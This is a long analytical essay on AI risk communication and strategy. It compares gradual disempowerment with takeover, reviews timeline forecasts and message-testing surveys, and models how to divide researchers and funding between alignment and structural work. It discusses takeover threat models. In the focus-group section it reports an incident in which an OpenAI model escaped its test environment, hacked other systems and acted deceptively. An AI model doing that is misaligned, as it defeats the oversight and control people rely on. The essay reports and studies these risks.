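The word "gradual" may encourage people to wait. Rob Miles, who explains AI risk to the public, has suggested "inexorable disempowerment" instead. This is some evidence that "gradual" misleads people, though it is only one person's judgement. But "inexorable" suggests that nobody can stop the process, and Kulveit and colleagues believe people still can.

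The word "gradual" in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't mean the process takes decades. Mowshowitz compares it to "slow takeoff", a term AI safety researchers use for progress towards superhuman AI that could still take only a handful of years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested 5 to 10 years when he summarised the paper. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner than that.

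He distinguishes between when people lose any realistic way to recover and when they suffer the worst effects. One forecast he quotes puts human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. These are informal guesses, but if they are even roughly right, people could lose the ability to recover while life still seemed fairly normal, and Davidson's period for learning would end before most of them knew it was under way.

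### What short timelines change

The forecast arrival of very capable AI moved much closer in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

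They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much, meaning roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast could easily move again. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Daniel Kokotajlo had already brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

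If the new forecast is right, it strengthens the case for dealing with takeover first. A twenty-year process of change in the tax system will not have got far by 2028, and by then companies may have built systems that nobody can control. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for the industry to pause or slow down. A legislator who believes them has little reason to start with taxes on AI profits.

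The same forecast weakens the case for waiting, because gradual disempowerment would happen faster too. Suppose a country needs four years to notice a problem, pass a law and bring it into force. It can try five times and learn from its mistakes if automation takes twenty years, but only once if automation takes five. Even if faster AI also provided faster help, as Davidson could answer, parliaments would still pass laws at human speed unless they handed much of the drafting and deciding to AI, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues are warning about.

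### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's warnings in November 2026 are especially relevant because he wrote the best-known early account of slow failure. He was giving that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Hinton's own message at the event as equally chilling.

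A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He also thought AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and methods from being stolen, and told them to stop "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

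Christiano has not necessarily abandoned the slow story for the fast one, since he had said in 2019 that the slow phase might last only about a year before a takeover. His definition of takeover in Toronto also allows for a gradual route, because it specifies who ends up with power but not how quickly they get it. He described a world where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. Some versions of gradual disempowerment would therefore count as takeover for him, although Kulveit and colleagues contrast the two.

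In 2019 Christiano played down the robots, and Vox played them down further. In 2026, writing for a general audience, he mentioned AI takeover in his first sentence, and reporters repeated it. A well-known researcher can do this more easily than an unknown campaigner, but the coverage shows that advocates don't always need a milder story to be heard.

Dates can still make a warning harder to believe. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told different groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible. None of the dates changed people's views much on retraining, basic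 income or other policies.

An advocate who says "2027" may sound less believable than one who says "eventually", even if 2027 is the better forecast. But the evidence for this is from early 2024, and people who have since watched AI improve may find a near date easier to accept.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

The main attraction of gradual disempowerment as a message is that it is less strange than other claims about existential risk, and so easier to accept. According to the distraction argument, the stranger claims also do damage by drawing attention away from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

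Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with both Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote the real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

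Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

An exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, which found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than the data support, but there is good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not distract individual readers from present harms.

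The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the result as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". But AI ethics researchers mostly complain about money, staff and regulators' attention, and a grant spent on one problem can't be spent on another, even if people worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

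Ngo and Wagner have the opposite worry, that talk about milder or more familiar harms will draw attention away from takeover. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, but the article concentrates on whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms, not the reverse. If people can worry about both, that is mildly reassuring for safety researchers too, though it does not settle the matter.

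### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners have tested messages about jobs and extinction against each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

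Jobs came first, and children also did well. Existential risk did worst overall and was last or second to last for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives.

Gradual disempowerment avoids the first of these obstacles, at least in the version where people stay comfortable. It still depends on rapid progress in AI, and only some versions relate directly to the listener's life. The survey did not include it, but for these reasons one might expect it to do better than extinction and worse than jobs. The nearest theme was probably inequality, which also did poorly, though it appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

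The test has other limits. People had to choose between the messages, so the scores measure which ones they preferred, not whether any would lead them to act. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also work for organisations that do campaigning and policy work, which gives them an interest in finding messages that work.

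A British trial by Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

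Extinction came last in both tests, so that finding is fairly solid for the general public. The ranking of jobs depends more on the alternatives, since jobs came first when the list left out the environment and well behind when the list included it. The public's favourite message may also have nothing to do with alignment. Someone who signs a petition because a data centre uses too much water might be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere with more water.

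As a counterexample, the forum post credits ControlAI, whose small team talks openly about extinction, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Neither message test included officials. A parliamentarian can spend an hour questioning an expert, while a survey respondent reads a sentence or two, so a message that fails with the public may still work in a private meeting.

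### Belief, priority and a real incident

People can accept that AI might kill everyone and still not treat it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Disbelief therefore can't explain why most of that 27% ranked other issues higher. A milder message would be easier for the other voters to believe, but people might give it even lower priority because it also sounds less serious.

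Wording seems to have a limited effect on support for regulation in general. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported on 1,007 likely voters who answered questions about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight wordings. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute campaigns for such oversight, but since every wording drew majority support, the majority probably does not depend on one favorable phrasing.

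Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) helps explain what makes an extreme risk believable. In July and August 2026, the firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a message. Participants supported six proposed policies, including a required kill switch and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

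In July the message backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

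The focus groups had no random assignment, and Engagious changed other parts of the message at the same time, for instance by openly comparing AI risk to science fiction. Still, the result suggests that takeover seemed strange partly because people lacked an example. By autumn 2026 advocates had several. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable incident. An advocate can point to a town that can no longer run its planning office without AI, but that won't horrify anyone in the same way.

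The groups also heard a claim that resembles gradual disempowerment, "AI is making people dumber." It did badly in July because users did not think it applied to them. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better in August. Krueger reported that many people understand gradual disempowerment as deskilling, so advocates who explain it that way may be using one of its less persuasive forms.

None of these tests compared a full disempowerment message with messages about takeover and jobs. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment about giving AI work in welfare, taxation and bail decisions. Some participants read only about the benefits. Others also read about a drawback, such as the risk that government could become dependent on the AI or that people might be unable to fully contest its decisions. The researchers then measured people's sense of control, their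 trust in government and their willingness to delegate.

Dependence in one public service is only the start of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A fuller test would add that the loss could be permanent and that the people in charge could lose control as well. It would also have to ask about particular policies, since someone who supports "oversight" may not support more money for alignment research, or a rule that keeps human staff in a ministry. The phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous in a survey. A commenter on an AI safety forum argued that most people take it to mean that companies, employers and governments use AI in ways ordinary people have no say in.

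### The cost of leading with a familiar worry

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement should take up worries people already have, such as job loss and the power of AI executives, because protests about future superintelligence attract so few people. But many of the advocates who would follow this advice mainly fear an AI takeover.

Suppose an advocate spends ten minutes at a hearing on clerical jobs, then supports a bill that would require a kill switch in the most capable models. A legislator asks how the two are connected, and she admits that her real fear is AI killing everyone. He may now doubt what she said about jobs, even if all of it was true. If she had started with her real fear, he might have found her odd, but he would have had no reason to think she was hiding something.

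Critics already make this complaint. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published in a newsletter, expresses respect for people who sincerely worry about extinction, despite deep disagreement with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message works against AI. Familiar messages can also arouse suspicion for partisan reasons. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked a survey about AI and the cost of living as a Democratic Party messaging document, because the survey's final slide identified the language that most increased support for Democrats.

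The advocates have made these attacks easier by publishing their strategy, which an opponent could quote at the hearing. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people around everyday concerns to create demand for measures that reduce AI risks more generally. Engagious planned to start with present concerns and "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks".

But an advocate can honestly start with present harms if she believes they matter and goes on to say what else she fears. Stopping at jobs would be evasive, but the message Engagious recommends moves from jobs and privacy to AI as a threat in its own right before calling for any regulation.

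Kulveit and colleagues can honestly warn about gradual disempowerment because they believe in the risk. The same warning would be more awkward for someone who agrees with Davidson that it is much less likely than takeover but notices that audiences prefer it. The experiments above don't measure how much trust that person would lose if listeners learned of their actual view. Krueger avoided this problem at the Capitol by raising both fears in the same remarks, so his audience could decide which to take more seriously.

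## How to divide people and money between technical and governance work

Krueger could raise both fears in the same speech, but the time a researcher spends on one problem is not available for the other. Structural work overlaps with both technical safety and governance. It studies how the economy, the state and culture could keep serving people they no longer need. Very few people do this work, so a small shift in researchers and grants would affect it greatly.

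### Problems that each field leaves to another

Jan Kulveit noticed that people he talked to about gradual disempowerment kept relying on a different part of society to solve each problem he raised. When he said automation could take away people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute wealth. When he said a state might stop responding to people it no longer needed, they pointed to democratic institutions and cultural values. When he said AI could change culture too, they went back to economic or political remedies. He called this a shell game, borrowing the term from a writer who had used it for alignment plans in which the hard part is always in some component that nobody is analysing.

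Suppose an economist designs a public fund that pays every citizen a share of AI profits. She leaves political scientists to explain what would stop a government from taking the money back. A political scientist answers that voters would punish the government, and assumes they will have honest information. A media researcher expects voters to get that information from truthful AI assistants. An alignment researcher knows how to build such an assistant, but leaves it to economists and regulators to make companies sell it. All four may have done good work, but nobody has shown that the fund would survive.

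Specialists can usually rely on one another's work, but not when the parts they study can fail for the same reason. If the economy, the state and culture each have a 10% chance of failing to protect people, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a thousand. If the failures share a cause, it could be as many as one in ten. Kulveit thinks they do, because AI reduces the need for people in all three. His argument therefore supports hiring people who study the connections between them, since ten more economists who studied only economics would not help much.

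A major funder has made a similar complaint about AI safety in general. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators.

Kulveit also described a "flinch", in which a researcher follows the argument about jobs, then starts discussing whether machines could outcompete people even at massage, and never gets to the arguments about the state or culture. He thought this was partly due to incentives, because AI companies planned around technical risks and it is hard to get grants for a subject that crosses several disciplines. He guessed that fewer than ten academic economists took the problem seriously.

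He admitted that he didn't really know what was going on, and his readers suggested simpler explanations for the neglect, such as that people see many grand theories about AI and civilisation, most of them bad, and have little time to check them. One reader who knew the paper's authors had spent 20 to 30 minutes on it and still found it hard to be sure what it claimed. Another admitted to supporting many ideas like this one without ever working on any of them. If these readers are right, the problem is neglected, but that is little evidence of whether it is important.

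### Ngo's case for political understanding

Richard Ngo wants more political thinking for a broader reason. In a 2024 talk he divided the history of AI safety, and of the effective altruism movement that has supported much of it, into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people mostly worked out ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and started directing money. In the third, they now influence laws and international summits. Mistakes at this stage can do as much harm as successes do good, because a bad law affects everyone, whereas a start-up that fails usually just goes bust.

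Ngo blamed environmentalism for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, and used it as a warning that AI safety could make comparable mistakes. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to make a bioweapon want central control over the most capable models, but that control could make it easier for a small group, or for AI itself, to take over. Spreading the models widely, as people who fear concentrated power want, helps terrorists. Ngo asked for rules with strong checks and balances that both sides could trust, and compared the task to writing a constitution.

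This argument supports structural work, even though Ngo distrusts "gradual disempowerment" as a label for it. It also implies that such work can do more harm than good. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) asks applicants to consider whether their project could worsen other extreme risks, such as those from power-seeking AI, and warns that tools for checking a model's loyalties could also help a state control how companies train models.

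The talk also shows how easily political thinking goes wrong. Ngo said that the American economy had grown about twice as fast as Europe's over twenty years, and attributed this basically to regulation. A commenter replied that population growth explained most of the gap. From 2000 to 2022 the American economy grew 55% and the EU's 35%, while their populations grew about 20% and 5%. With the EU's population growth, the American economy would have grown 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 = 1.36), almost the same as the EU's. Other commenters then found sources that do show a widening gap in productivity, though the result depends partly on how statisticians adjust for prices. A field that wants to give political advice would need people who already know about such disputes, as well as technical researchers who have become interested in politics.

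### Reasons to put alignment first

Many safety researchers would still assign the next person to alignment work. One commenter thought Kulveit's "flinch" was mostly a conscious choice, because structural threats are vague and other threats seem "more obviously real and more shovel-ready". He wanted researchers to work out detailed scenarios. If someone objects that the state will handle the problem, for instance, he thought they should describe what that state might look like in five years. Alignment researchers had to do the same when their abstract arguments failed to convince people.

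A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper has since published a list of projects that might help with solutions, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. The list answers the complaint that there is nothing to start on, but it doesn't show that finishing the projects would change what governments or companies do. Another commenter doubted that academic economists have any influence on governments' AI policies, and could think of no economist since Milton Friedman who had changed policy much.

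Other work may also depend on solving alignment first. A well-designed public fund is useless if AI systems take over before it pays out. Aligned AI might also help people solve the structural problem later. Kulveit agreed that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. But he objected to leaving the problem to future AI, because a company or government will probably have built that AI and decided whom it serves. By then, weaker systems may already have made people less important inside those institutions.

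Both sides have a point about timing, but neither argument is enough to decide how many people should work on each problem. That also depends on how many already do.

### How many people work on what

The most detailed public count of organisations and staff appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. It lists 70 technical organisations with roughly 600 full-time staff, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with roughly 500. Its writer had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so in three years the technical workforce doubled and the non-technical one grew fivefold, from a quarter of the total to almost half.

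The count has large errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question. In March 2026, Olson (2026) gave a rougher estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

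Nobody seems to have counted structural work separately. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment as an "emerging priority", while power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration are among its core problems. Its profile of gradual disempowerment, labelled "exploratory", gives no headcount but names four places to do relevant research. One, Coefficient Giving, is mainly a funder. The others are Kulveit's research group, Forethought and Rethink Priorities, which had 5, 8 and 5 staff in the 2025 count. Some of those 18 people work on other things, and some people elsewhere do structural work, so the figure only suggests that the total was in the tens.

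All these numbers are probably too low by now. An April 2026 review of AI safety hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. The reviewer also found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guessed that several hundred people complete them annually. Most of the research fellows are junior, and organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise them. For policy work, organisations need experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and the law. The review had no separate category for structural work either.

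### Where the money goes

Technical work has far more money than it had two years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

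The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers more funders. Nine of them have figures for both 2025 and 2026, which total about $540 million and an expected $1.8 billion respectively. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin doesn't separate technical work from governance.

Governance and structural work show up mainly in calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered policy, law, international coordination and technical tools for regulators. Longview Philanthropy's call closed in July, with grants typically between $100,000 and $2 million a year. One of its twelve areas is close to gradual disempowerment, since it includes the risk that governments will rely on income from AI and no longer depend on their citizens. But the call as a whole is about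 a small group of people gaining control, and it excludes proposals on "adjacent issues", including general AI safety and existing inequalities.

Foundations outside AI safety also fund work on AI and society. Granted's *Humanity AI Initiative 2026 Open Call for People-Centered AI Grants* describes a coalition of ten American foundations that launched a five-year, $500 million programme (about $100 million a year) in October 2025. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2026) offered €2 million for work on how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. An economist studying how workers keep their bargaining power might get funding from either programme, though neither is about humans permanently losing control.

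Funders have not published a total for each kind of work, so nobody can say what share of the $1.8 billion goes to governance, let alone to governance work on structural risk.

### What one more person is worth

A simple formula shows how these numbers affect the decision:

value of one more person = size of the risk × tractability ÷ people already working on it

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Dividing by the number of people assumes that doubling a field's size always adds the same amount of progress, whether it grows from 20 people to 40 or from 600 to 1,200. Under this assumption, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so each new person adds less than the one before.

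Davidson roughly estimates that the risk of AI takeover is ten times the risk of gradual disempowerment, so suppose their sizes are 10 and 1. Suppose also that 600 people do technical work, as in the 2025 count, and 20 do structural work, slightly more than the 18 at the three research groups. If both problems are equally tractable, the value of adding one person is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 for structural work and 10 ÷ 600 = 0.017 for technical work. Adding a person to structural work is therefore three times as valuable, even though it addresses the smaller risk, because so few people work on it.

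That lead is easy to lose.

| Change to the assumptions | One more person on structural work | One more person on technical work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Structural work is a third as tractable | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 60 people already do structural work | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Only 100 of the 600 work on aligning systems more capable than people | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Solving alignment would also remove the whole structural risk | 0.05 | 0.018 |

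If structural work is less than a third as tractable as technical work, technical work is the better choice. Critics who call the structural threat vague could easily believe that it is. Structural work also loses its lead after 40 newcomers, because each of them makes the problem less neglected. So even the version that favours structural work supports adding only a few dozen people, not moving half the field.

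The fourth row may matter most, because the result can depend largely on how the two fields are defined. Nguyen and Barnett pointed out that much of the safety community does indirect work. If only 100 people work directly on aligning very capable systems, that problem is neglected too, and the next person is worth twice as much there as on structural work. Counting every labour economist who studies automation would also make structural work look less neglected.

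In the last row, even if aligned AI would completely take care of gradual disempowerment, the benefit of technical work rises only from 10 to 11, which hardly changes the comparison. The argument that alignment is a precondition has more effect if structural work is worthless without alignment. In that case, if alignment has a one in five chance of succeeding, the value of structural work falls from 0.05 to 0.01, below that of technical work. But this counts the chance that alignment fails twice if the estimated size of the structural risk already accounts for it.

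### Where the calculation misleads

The formula wrongly treats people as interchangeable. Suppose an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI models, would be a quarter as productive in political economy. She would add 0.0125 there and 0.017 in interpretability, so she should stay. A historian of taxation might be a tenth as productive in interpretability as a trained researcher. He would add 0.0017 there and 0.05 on structural work, so it makes sense to recruit him for the latter. The recommendations differ even though the risks and headcounts are the same in both cases.

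Structural work can grow without taking people or money from technical work. 80,000 Hours thinks that philosophers, historians, economists, sociologists and political scientists would be especially useful on gradual disempowerment, along with people who know machine learning. Most of them were never going to work on alignment. Longview offers to buy them out of teaching or pay for a career change. The foundations behind Humanity AI probably would not have spent their $500 million on interpretability either.

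Grantmakers' time is harder to add. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the whole field has the same problem, because dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but only a tiny number of advisers can vet the projects. A new structural programme could therefore hold back alignment grants without taking any of their money, if the same person has to assess both. Hiring a grantmaker who knows political science would avoid most of this problem.

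Much of the expected funding also depends on AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to safety funding if the companies' valuations fell by, say, 80%. Such a fall would hurt both technical and structural work. Structural researchers may have a further reason to want other funders, because some of these researchers will conclude that AI companies should not sell products that fully replace workers.

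Finally, some of the growth in structural work is only relabelling. If ten people who study oversight of AI systems start to call their work research on gradual disempowerment, the structural headcount rises from 20 to 30, but nobody does anything different. This does some harm, because the problem then looks less neglected than it is. Grant headings are just as unreliable. Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* includes a project to solicit research on safeguards that users cannot strip out of openly released models. The project is connected with power, since safer open models would let more people use AI, but another funder could have listed the same research under technical safety.

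### What dilution would look like in the data

If the field started with 600 technical and 20 structural researchers, and a year later 50 people said they did structural work, that increase could have several explanations.

| What happened | Technical | Structural | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 economists and historians joined | 600 | 50 | None, unless they used up grantmakers' time |
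| 30 alignment researchers moved and nobody replaced them | 570 | 50 | Resources lost |
| 30 alignment researchers renamed the same projects | 570 | 50 | None at first |
| 30 newcomers chose structural work over alignment | 600 | 50 | Growth lost |

Only the second and fourth rows show dilution of resources. Headcounts alone don't distinguish the second row from the third, or the first from the fourth. To distinguish them, one would have to read what the 30 people worked on before and after, and ask the newcomers what they would otherwise have done. Even if people did move to structural work, that wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. With the starting numbers above, the first 30 people to move would do more good in structural work, provided they were as productive there.

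Existing figures don't show governance growing at the expense of alignment. The number of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, even though their share of the workforce fell from 75% to about 55%. A model from the 2022 estimate had predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the new count was 620, though part of the difference may come from a better list of organisations. These counts end only months after the gradual disempowerment paper came out, so they are mostly evidence that governance can grow quickly without shrinking technical work.

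Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding has risen about sixfold since 2024, so it is hard to argue that the new framing has deprived technical work of funds. The framing could still have changed what the funds pay for, because a total that includes security and fieldbuilding can rise while the share for aligning very capable systems falls.

Funders could find out whether structural work draws people away from alignment by asking on the grant application what applicants did last year and what they would do without the grant. If most would be teaching economics, funding them takes no researchers from alignment. If most would be working on how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, the funder has a reason to check that somebody else is doing that work.
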